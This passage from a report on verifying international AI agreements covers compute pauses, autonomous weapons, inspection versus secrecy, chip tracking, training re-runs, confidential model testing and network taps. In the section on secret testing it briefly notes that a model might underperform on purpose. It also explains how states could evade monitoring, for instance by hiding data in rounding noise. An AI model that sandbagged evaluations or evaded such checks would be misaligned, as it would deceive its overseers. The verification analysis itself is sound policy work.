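Existing chips are a more immediate problem. Governments would have to register nearly all of them and prevent their use for training until inference-only chips replaced them. Fithian expects purchase and tax records to help, since the chips are expensive. Until the replacement was complete, inspectors would still need to monitor ordinary chips, and the other side might not trust the monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort in which states switch off or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the hardware has no power. This would be among the easiest limits to check, but the state would lose all the economic benefit of running its models. *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for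 American companies, includes a milder stopgap that would require the companies to use all their computing for inference. This needs no new chips, but someone would have to confirm what the existing ones are doing.

Efficiency gains could keep the pause from lasting ten years, as the researchers acknowledge. They write in the Mint article that going significantly beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. If it takes 200,000 chips for one year, a state that had hidden 20,000 would need ten years at today's efficiency, the length of the whole pause. After two years of threefold annual gains, it would need only 13 months, and after two years of sixfold annual gains, a little over three months.

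The pause also does nothing about existing models. OpenAI has rated Astra at its highest level of concern for hacking, and inference-only chips would run Astra more cheaply. Users could keep improving its results with better scaffolding and larger budgets. The proposal is better suited to preventing far more capable systems, especially ones that AI helps train, than to containing present dangers.

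Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is pausing too. The researchers also warn that existing developers could become monopolists, since nobody could train competing models. They suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared work. Each preserve would need close inspection because it would contain the hardware that the pause removes elsewhere.

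### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon, in the sense most governments are debating, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. For example, a drone might carry a camera, a radio link and an onboard computer that recognises vehicles. In the permitted version, the software marks a likely target, sends the picture to an operator and waits for approval. The forbidden version has the same airframe, camera and explosive, but its software attacks without waiting.

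A state could make this change with a software update, perhaps to thousands of drones in one night. Inspectors who had read the code would not know what the drones were running the next day. The state would also have a plausible reason to keep the forbidden software ready, since an enemy may jam the radio link. Breakout could therefore take hours, far less than any inspection schedule allows for.

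Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), conclude that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, but narrower agreements may be possible. They discuss four ways to make such agreements verifiable: intrusive inspections, limits on a weapon's physical features, rules about observable behaviour, and limits on computing hardware. They see inspections as vulnerable because a country could update a weapon's software after an inspection. Limits on physical features avoid this problem because a software update can't change those features. For example, inspectors could check a ban on nuclear-armed aircraft without cockpits by looking at the aircraft, although the ban wouldn't cover most autonomous weapons.

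Behaviour can reveal autonomy too. If an operator needs 20 seconds to consider a target, ten operators can approve at most 300 attacks in ten minutes. If a force with ten operators carried out 1,000 attacks in that time, most of the targets must have received less than 20 seconds of human consideration, or none. Drones that kept choosing new targets while their radio links were jammed would be stronger evidence. Vaynman and Volpe also suggest regulating behaviour where capabilities are too hard to check, but they acknowledge the drawback that other states can respond only after the damage is done.

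### Sealed records of human decisions

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed a way to check for human control without revealing military secrets as a matter of routine. They are the principal authors of a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who support limits on military robots. As Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, observe, the measures a treaty needs depend partly on how hard it is to distinguish prohibited systems from permitted ones. Their proposal works roughly as follows:

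1. For each attack, the weapon system records what the operator saw, the command the operator gave and what the weapon then did.
2. The state calculates a cryptographic hash of the record, which is a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered even one pixel of the video.
3. It gives the hash to an international body and keeps the record itself secret.
4. If investigators later question an attack, the state shows them that record, and they recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody has changed it.

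The hash prevents a state from rewriting a record after questions arise, but not from sealing a false one. A state could generate a fake command at the moment of the attack, or leave the attack out. Suppose 2% of a state's recorded attacks had no human approval, and investigators examined 100 records at random. They would have an 87% chance of picking at least one unapproved attack, but they would catch it only if the false record contained a mistake. Video of the attack from other sources, or testimony from the operators, could expose such a mistake.

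A genuine record may also show that an operator approved every suggestion within a second. It would prove that a person pressed the button, but not that the person exercised any judgment. A treaty would have to define how much time and information an operator needs.

Besides the records, Gubrud and Altmann's plan in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* includes routine inspections of the places where states develop, make and store remotely operated or nearly autonomous weapons. They also expect national intelligence to reveal any violation large enough to be a significant strategic threat. That is plausible for a new fleet built in secret, but doubtful for a known fleet that needs only new software to violate the ban.

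### The United Nations talks

Autonomous weapons have been on the UN's agenda since 2013. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members had held three informal meetings on the subject by 2016, according to *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer, 2016). A formal group of government experts began meeting in 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single major military power can block a result.

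In 2023 the members asked the group to draw up elements of a possible agreement and to report to their review conference in November 2026. The task did not include negotiating a treaty, which would require a further consensus among the members. Impatient governments have turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2024 it voted by 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among those opposed, and in late 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution. The Assembly can organise talks, but any resulting agreement would not bind countries that refuse to sign it.

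The participants also disagree about what they would be banning. In 2022 China proposed prohibiting only weapons that meet every condition on a list, including that nobody can stop them once launched and that they learn and expand their abilities on their own. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, and a drone with an off switch would escape the ban. Such a narrow definition would make the rule easy to comply with but mostly irrelevant. A broader one would cover weapons that matter, but states would have to solve the software problem.

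### Two promises of human control

At their meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so the main change was that China joined. The statement is highly relevant because it was written and concerned a single decision of enormous importance, but it fails the other three tests. Governments' procedures for ordering a nuclear attack are among their most closely guarded secrets, and neither country offered to let the other see them.

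States probably have their own reasons to keep this promise, since few leaders would want to hand such a decision to a machine. But the statement leaves open how far AI may shape the decision. A president could personally give the order within minutes, relying on an AI system that had wrongly identified an incoming attack, and the decision would still have been under human control in the literal sense.

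The November 2026 understanding is broader and less definite. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed at a meeting in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, VOA reported. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, so neither side could cite a text if it accused the other of breaking it.

"Involved" could mean that a person approves each attack, that a person can stop an attack, or only that a person switched the system on. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because people react too slowly. These guns would break the promise if a person had to approve each attack, but almost no weapon would break it if a person only had to switch the system on. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that without clear limits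 on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He also said that concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start or escalate a conflict are still lacking. The two governments could work through such scenarios together to learn which decisions they had in mind, without inspecting anything.

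## Why inspection also gives away secrets

Even when inspectors could check a rule, a state may not let them in, because they would also see things that have nothing to do with the rule. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limits on arms. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Arms races are costly, so there is usually some agreement that would leave both sides better off.
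2. An agreement holds only if each side would probably detect cheating soon enough to respond.
3. If spies and satellites can't detect it, the state being checked has to give inspectors access.
4. That access may expose weaknesses, and the other side may then prefer to exploit them than to keep the agreement.
5. If catching cheats takes more access than a state can safely give, no level of access works and there is no deal.

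Without the danger in the fourth step, states in their model could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because a state could open everything to inspection. Fear of cheating alone therefore can't explain arms races.

The invented payoffs used earlier can illustrate this. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a side that races while the other holds back gets 4. Suppose a state has nine relevant sites. Its rival has a 10% chance of catching a violation without inspections, and each site the state opens to inspectors adds 10 percentage points. Each open site also improves the rival's prospects in a race by 0.5 if the sites hold few secrets and by 0.8 if they hold many.

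| Open sites | Chance of detection | Value of cheating | Value of exploiting the inspections, few secrets | Value of exploiting the inspections, many secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 40% | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 60% | 2.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

If the sites hold few secrets, opening three of them to inspection works, because cheating and exploiting the inspections are both worth less than 3. If they hold many secrets, opening two doesn't deter cheating and opening three gives away too much, so the two sides end up in a race that neither wants.

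Coe and Vaynman discuss Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Many of the disputed visits were to Saddam Hussein's palaces or to the security office that both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Similarly, a state that turns inspectors away from a data centre may be hiding a forbidden training run or protecting other secrets.

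Coe and Vaynman support their account with records of what officials feared, but those fears can change even when the technology does not. In the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders decided that inspections of missile sites would embarrass their armed forces more than weaken them, and an agreement followed in 1987. Vaynman's later book gives domestic change a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, the book argues that uncertainty from events such as a change of leader can make arms control possible.

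### Three inspections or seven

In the talks on banning nuclear tests, the two sides accepted inspection in principle but could not agree on how much. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors might have to visit the site. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), written in December 1962, Kennedy recalled that the United States had first insisted on 12 to 20 visits a year and then asked for 8 to 10. Khrushchev was offering two or three. He believed that an American negotiator had hinted at two to four, which the negotiator denied.

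The US Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman* records the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, saying that the only remaining difference was the number of inspections. The United States lowered its demand to seven a year in early 1963, while Khrushchev stayed at three. In April, according to the press report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, the United States and Britain proposed about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. Khrushchev had just hinted that he might withdraw his own offer. The treaty that the three countries signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

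A visit was more useful when instruments had already narrowed the search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 unexplained tremors occur in a year and one is a secret test. Three visits to sites chosen at random have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven have a 14% chance. If better seismic stations cut the unexplained tremors to ten, the chances rise to 30% and 70%, so three visits with good instruments are more likely to find the test than seven with poor ones. Kennedy therefore wrote in his letter that he wanted unmanned stations in the most earthquake-prone areas, while the Soviet Union had suggested places outside them.

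Espionage was a real concern. Kennedy offered to take any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on the way to a site, and he admitted that a suspicious tremor might come from near a secret defence installation. The outcome fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, since the countries banned the tests they could detect from outside and left out those that required access to verify. But the theory doesn't explain why Moscow would accept three inspections but not seven. Kennedy also mentioned Congress's concerns, so domestic politics probably mattered too.

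### What inspectors could learn about AI

Daley writes that inspectors checking whether a training run stayed below a limit might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also show how quickly a country can expand its AI work, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve its armed forces.

| What inspectors could learn | What a rival could do with it | Whether the owner could undo the damage |
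|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model and remove its safeguards | No, though newer models make the copy less valuable |
| Training methods | Build similar models with less computing | No |
| Location, power supply and cooling of a data centre | Plan sabotage or an attack | Only by moving the site or protecting it better |
| Number of chips and how busy they are | Estimate how fast a project could grow | Partly, because the figures go out of date |
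| Military and intelligence uses | Prepare countermeasures | Partly, by changing plans |

Inspecting AI models carries a risk that counting missiles doesn't, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. Limiting how much data inspectors can take out would reduce this risk. At one kilobyte a day, the 800-gigabyte model from the earlier example would take about two million years to leak. But one kilobyte might be enough to describe a useful training method, and it would certainly be enough to give the position of a cooling plant.

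Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse where a state keeps its other secrets in the same place as the thing it has agreed to limit. Governments could therefore move military work into separate data centres and open only the civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman point to a similar division in the nuclear agreement with Iran, which allowed thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. In AI this would leave a large gap, because a state could carry out a forbidden training run in a military data centre just as well as in a civilian one.

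### Daley's three warnings

Daley argues that solving one of these difficulties can make another worse. He first warns that evidence of compliance and valuable secrets come from the same machines. He wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning the inspected state could confirm for itself what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. The 1987 missile agreement achieved something close to this at one factory, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. That worked because banned and permitted missiles differed physically, whereas two training runs may look the same from outside. Daley says we can only conjecture whether AI monitoring can be filterable against a state.

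Daley's second warning is that better monitoring can also mean better spying. Regular reports on a laboratory's total computing could reveal how often it runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better tools. Coe and Vaynman do find that satellites made agreements easier, as with the missile silos of the early 1970s. But satellites collect information from outside a country, with or without an agreement, while Daley is concerned with data that a state hands over.

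In the invented example, suppose new analytical tools raise the chance of detection by 10 percentage points at every level of access. If the sites hold many secrets, two open sites are now enough for a deal, whereas before, no number was enough. But if the same tools also raise the rival's gain from each site from 0.8 to 1.1, exploiting two sites is worth 3.2 and the deal fails again. Better monitoring therefore helps only if it improves detection faster than it improves spying.

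Daley's third warning, which draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that politicians decide how much doubt is acceptable. During the test-ban debates, scientists knew a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen if the state were caught. Daley expects similar arguments over how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect.

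Together the warnings form a loop. Fear of spying makes a state restrict access, the restrictions leave doubt, and domestic opponents on the other side use the doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Each step is plausible, but Daley applies the loop to a hypothetical agreement and gives no case in which all of it happened. The test-ban talks don't fit it well, since Washington reduced its demand from at least 12 visits to reportedly about four, though better seismology may explain some of that reduction. The talks still failed while the two sides were moving closer, so a negotiation can fail without the loop.

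### Distrust of the chips

A state may also distrust the equipment that does the checking. Some proposals would have AI chips keep records of their own use, but China would be less comfortable with this than the United States, because the American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) quotes an analyst who says Chinese companies still train their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with verification features built into chips.

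On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors (hidden ways into a device) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did.

The lawmakers' main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China. A House committee approved it in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). A version that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would give the Commerce Department a year to require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can reliably detect illegal diversion. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's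 access to AI chips*, chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

The act was not yet law in early December 2026. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland cites unnamed people who said congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but not endorsed it.

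The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him tracking was feasible. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its location-tracking software.

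The bill would allow inspections of facilities, statements by companies, or signals from the chips themselves. A signal can set a firm limit on how far a chip is from a server in a known place. The server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres. A reply timed by a server in Singapore could therefore show that a chip in southern Malaysia was not in China. A smuggler could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem further away. The method only works if nobody has copied the secret key that identifies the chip.

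However, location doesn't show who is using a chip, since a customer in Shenzhen can legally log in to one in Malaysia. These checks would also be one-sided, with an American company collecting the data for American officials. To Beijing, a law requiring them would confirm part of the regulator's complaint.

Distrust of foreign chips has not stopped Chinese buyers from seeking them. The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* describes about 500 procurement records from 2019 to 2025 in which Chinese military units sought Nvidia hardware. But a military buyer can keep a suspect chip off the internet, while a chip used for verification has to send data out. A state might therefore accept a foreign chip for its own work and still refuse to let it send data to a rival.

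### Whether confidential checks could help

The best reply to Coe and Vaynman is that inspectors may not need to see the secrets at all. They acknowledge that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off by looking at everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. In practice, both sides would have to trust it, and the UN inspectors in Iraq lost that trust. Confidentiality technology would replace the third party with sealed hardware that examines the data and releases only a result. For this to work, four things would have to be true:

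1. The rule comes down to a question with a short answer, such as whether any training run exceeded 10²⁵ operations.
2. Both sides can confirm that the hardware does only what its design says. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its design as an unsolved problem.
3. The answers reveal little, even to a rival who collects them for years and combines them with other information.
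4. Political leaders believe the result, including leaders who can't follow the mathematics.

The third condition conflicts with the need for early warning. Daily answers would show when a laboratory started and finished its large runs. Quarterly answers would reveal less, but if the 97-day run in the earlier example began just after one answer, the next would leave only about six days to respond before the run ended.

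The technology is also unfinished. Daley mentions research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, which is far short of testing a whole inspection system against a hostile state. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build several independent kinds of check, but they expect cheats to get around the hardware-based ones until much more research is done. Even a finished system would protect weights and methods better than locations, because a state has to reveal where a data centre is before anyone can install a device there.

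### Why a leader may refuse harmless inspection

Even if the technology worked perfectly and revealed only that a large training run was under way, a rival would gain time to react. Daley acknowledges that a state expecting a lasting lead might therefore still refuse inspection.

Coe and Vaynman's model gives more reason for optimism, because the side that is behind can compensate the leader for stopping. In a hypothetical example, the two sides have 10 to divide, and a race would leave the leader with 7 and its rival with 1, wasting the other 2. Both would do better with a deal that gave the leader 8 and the rival 2. But the leader would need to know that the rival would keep compensating it after catching up. In the model, the threat of returning to the race enforces such deals, but a leader that had let its lead disappear might no longer win that race.

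## Checking the computing that a country declares

Suppose two rivals overcome these obstacles and sign an agreement. Each must declare any training run above 10²⁵ operations, no run may exceed 10²⁶, and every declared model must pass an agreed test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. One state then declares the run from the earlier example, reporting that it used 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 chips over 97 days to produce a model with 400 billion weights. The data centre has 12,000 chips, and the state reports that the other 2,000 spent those days answering customers' requests.

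Baker and colleagues divide the checking of such a declaration into three questions:

- Did the chips really do the declared work? The state might have trained a different model from the one it reported.
- Does the declared work meet the rule? An honest declaration can describe a violation, such as a model that fails the weapons test.
- Is all use of the known chips accounted for? The 2,000 chips may have been training something too.

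They add a fourth, whether the state has large numbers of chips that it never declared, which calls for other methods.

A verification regime is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a state that wants to cheat can choose how. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time, a model that breaks the rule 80% of the time, undeclared work on known chips 60% of the time and a hidden data centre 20% of the time. A careful cheat would build the hidden data centre, so the regime's detection rate would be 20%, and improving the other three checks wouldn't change it. Baker and colleagues note as an exception that a state might combine small violations of several kinds.

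Adding a second, independent method where the regime is weakest helps much more. If it catches hidden data centres half the time, the two methods together catch 60% of them (1 − 0.8 × 0.5). Baker and colleagues therefore propose several "layers", each a set of methods that covers all four questions by itself. Three layers use hardware: security features inside the chips, taps on the data that passes between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The others rely on people, including whistleblowers.

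### Signed logs from the chips

With its declaration, the state can give inspectors a hash of each weights, data and code file instead of the files themselves, as in the proposal for sealed records of weapon attacks. It can then produce the files later inside secure equipment. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype in which the training platform produces a signed record of the data, settings and finished model, which outsiders can check for tampering. So far the prototype handles only small tasks with tables and images.

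A record is more convincing if it comes from the chips themselves. That would work as follows:

1. When a chip starts up, it checks that its system software carries an approved digital signature, and it refuses to run any other. This is called secure boot.
2. The approved software records the code and data that the chip processes.
3. The chip signs the record with a secret key that its owner cannot read.
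4. Inspectors check the signature and compare the record with the declaration.

The signature shows which chip produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the state has handed over every record. Baker and colleagues outline a design that would also stop a state from deleting records or failing to create them, but only a more limited version exists as working software.

Some of the security features needed to check declared chips are already common. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 chip has keys fused into it at the factory, accepts only signed system software and can prove its identity to a remote computer. These features mainly protect customers from hackers and dishonest cloud companies. But an inspected state would have the chips in its own buildings and could spend years looking for flaws. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found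 in 2024 in such features of Intel and AMD products. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Re-running parts of the training

Inspectors can also repeat some of the training and see whether they get the same result. Computer scientists developed the idea as "proof of learning", and Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that states use it to police rules on large training runs. It relies on checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save as training proceeds:

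1. The state saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and promptly gives inspectors its hash, together with a hash of the data used since the last one.
2. Inspectors choose some intervals at random.
3. The state loads the checkpoint, data and code for each chosen interval into a secure group of computers.
4. These computers repeat the training and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

If the state in the example saved 1,000 checkpoints, each interval would cover about 2.3 hours of training. The weights alone would fill 800 terabytes. Repeating 30 intervals would take 3% of the original computing, or about 29 days on 1,000 chips. If a tenth of the intervals were false, inspectors would have a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one were false, they would have a 3% chance of picking it.

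The results will rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it gets 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the sum to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips make vast numbers of such additions in an order that can change from run to run.

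Inspectors therefore have to accept a close match, and a state might try to fabricate records that come close enough. Baker and colleagues say inspectors would need further tests to catch this, and list detecting deliberately misleading data and code as an unsolved problem.

Both sides also have to trust the computers that do the re-running. In Baker and colleagues' design, the inspecting side supplies and guards the chips, while the inspected state controls what information leaves the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such shared computing infrastructure "a tall order". In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI, Cankaya proposes repeating each check on several different machines and comparing the answers, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

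If enough intervals match, inspectors can be fairly confident that the declared data and code produced the declared weights. They still would not know what the other 2,000 chips were used for during the 97 days.

### Testing a model in secret

The agreement also requires a weapons test, which the state won't want to run by giving away its weights. The inspectors have secrets too, because a state that saw the questions could train its model to pass. Confidential computing is meant to protect both sides. It uses an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read:

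1. Both sides examine and approve the program that will run the test.
2. The enclave proves that it is genuine and is running that program and nothing else.
3. The state sends in the encrypted weights, and the inspectors send in the encrypted questions.
4. The program checks that the weights match the hash in the declaration, runs the test and releases only the verdict.
5. The enclave erases everything else.

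A result of only "pass" or "fail" reveals very little about the model. It also has all the weaknesses of the test, including that a model might underperform on purpose. The approved program could train the model further, which was the best way to expose underperformance in AISI's auditing game, but the state would have to agree to this.

Organisations have tried this at least twice. In 2024 Britain's AISI and Anthropic ran a pilot with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, on H100 chips in Microsoft's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how a researcher wrote the test using dummy versions of the model and the questions, and then both organisations reviewed the code and signed their approval. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing. However, the pilot used no real secrets.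 GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

The second pilot did use confidential material. Google DeepMind (2026) announced it on 27 August as the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model, though the model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is one of Google's smaller ones. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the research institute AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model with unpublished questions. The testers could not see its weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's answers. These claims come from the participants.

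EleutherAI, a research group, has worked with OpenMined on a related method for examining training data, and describes a demonstration in which outsiders could query an unpublished dataset. Inspectors could use a similar method to check compliance with a rule against training on certain kinds of biological data.

The pilots show that cooperative organisations can run a confidential test, but rivals would be harder to satisfy. The second pilot ran on the cloud service of the company whose model was under test. Participants in both pilots relied on security features designed by commercial chipmakers. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust such companies to resist foreign governments, let alone the companies' own governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

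Confidential computing also has commercial uses, so companies are likely to keep improving it even without a treaty. For instance, Anthropic's stated reasons for adopting it are to protect its model weights from theft and to prove that it keeps users' data private.

### Accounting for the other 2,000 chips

Over 97 days, the site had about 27.9 million chip-hours. The declared training run used 23.3 million, leaving 4.7 million for customers' requests. If the 2,000 chips serving customers had been training a secret model instead, they would have reached 10²⁵ operations in about 145 days. Inspectors can look for signs of this in the site's power use, the data moving along its cables and the answers that customers received.

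**Power and other sensors.** Sensors outside the chips can measure power, temperature and electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would look for chips that used more power than the declared work needed, or for work that took suspiciously long. They would need good estimates of how much time and power an honest operator would have used for the same work. Baker and colleagues list both estimates as open research problems.

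Small measurement errors can hide a lot of computing at a large site. If the sensors are accurate to within 5%, they could miss 600 of the 12,000 chips, and those 600 would perform about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. At a site with 100,000 chips, they could miss 5,000, enough for 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, or about six times the declaration threshold. Putting a sensor on every chip would reduce the error, but states would have to make and install millions of sensors.

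A **network tap** copies data as it passes along a cable. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, so taps between them could reveal training on chips that were supposedly serving customers. But capturing all of this traffic would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. Taps are also useless on encrypted data unless the inspectors' equipment has the key. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists other open questions, such as whether an optical signal needs amplifying after a tap has split it. The paper suggests starting with a demonstration on chips that only run models.

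*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the taps at the edge of the data centre instead. Everything entering or leaving would pass through a gateway, which would give inspectors a hash of each message while the state kept the message. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random, and the state would have to show in a secure facility that its declared work explained the matching messages. A glass splitter on the inspectors' cable would let the state confirm that they received only hashes.

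The gateway would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it wouldn't prevent the work. It also depends on guards and inspections to make sure the data has no other way out. Nobody has built one yet. A software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

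The main remaining leak comes from the same rounding differences that complicate re-running. Inspectors have to tolerate small variations in a model's answers, so a state could hide information in them. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out the 800-gigabyte model in about 44 hours.

**Checks on the model's answers.** If the 2,000 chips really served customers, the answers should have come from a declared model. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the computer generates this randomness from a starting number called a seed. A checker who has the model and the seed can therefore predict almost every token. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and that the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives.

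One method reruns the declared model on the finished text, scores how far each token departs from the model's prediction, and compares the average with results from honest operators. With about 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a compressed version that stored each weight in four bits. Subtle changes were harder to detect when honest operators used different kinds of chips. For one model, a slight increase in the randomness setting was hard to tell from ordinary rounding differences. Checking the answers takes less computing than producing them, because a chip can process finished text three to five times as fast as it can write it.

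Engineers are also trying to make the answers exactly repeatable. Software can force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, but this slows them down. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes letting the model generate tokens at normal speed, checking them in a repeatable way before the user sees them, and redoing any that don't match. Exact repeatability would remove most of the room for hidden messages, and a simple comparison would be enough to check the answers.

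In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the re-running, because it shows that a computer did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. It is far too slow at present. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a small model would take about 18 days, plus another 23 days of preparation.

All these checks cover only the answers that the state discloses. They can show that a declared model produced those answers, but inspectors still need sensors or taps to know whether the chips did anything else.

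### How many inspections are enough

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a forbidden run used a fraction *f* of the chips, and every inspected log from those chips would reveal it, then *n* random inspections find it with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a run used a fraction *f* of the chips, inspectors need about 3/*f* inspections for a 95% chance of checking at least one of them. That is about 300 inspections if the run used 1% of the chips, and about 3,000 if it used 0.1%. Cankaya and colleagues give a similar figure of 3,200 checks to detect a 0.1% rate of misreported records with 96% confidence.

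For a given fraction of chips, the total number makes almost no difference to this calculation, but the larger the total, the smaller the fraction a dangerous run would need. Training with 10²⁵ operations in 97 days takes about 3,000 chips. That is a quarter of the chips at the 12,000-chip site, where 11 inspections would give a 95% chance of finding the run. In a country with a million declared chips, it is 0.3%, and inspectors would need about 1,000 inspections for the same chance.

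Deterrence may require fewer inspections. In the first example of two rivals deciding whether to race, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection passed one third. For a run on 1% of the chips, 41 inspections would be enough to reach that chance. When winning the race was worth more, the required chance rose to 78%, which would take 150 inspections.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

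- *The list of chips is complete.* Inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.
- *The state can't predict or influence the sample.* If it can move the forbidden work away from a chip before the inspectors arrive, extra visits add little.
- *A log from a forbidden run always reveals it.* If only half of them do, inspectors need about 600 inspections instead of 300. If the state can forge all the logs perfectly, no number is enough.
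- *The logs last long enough.* If chips overwrite them after a month, inspectors who come later will find nothing.
- *Honest logs never look suspicious.* If one in 1,000 does, 300 inspections have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 3,000 have a 95% chance.

The last assumption creates a trade-off, because inspecting more chips to catch smaller violations also produces more false alarms.

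### From a mismatch to a verdict

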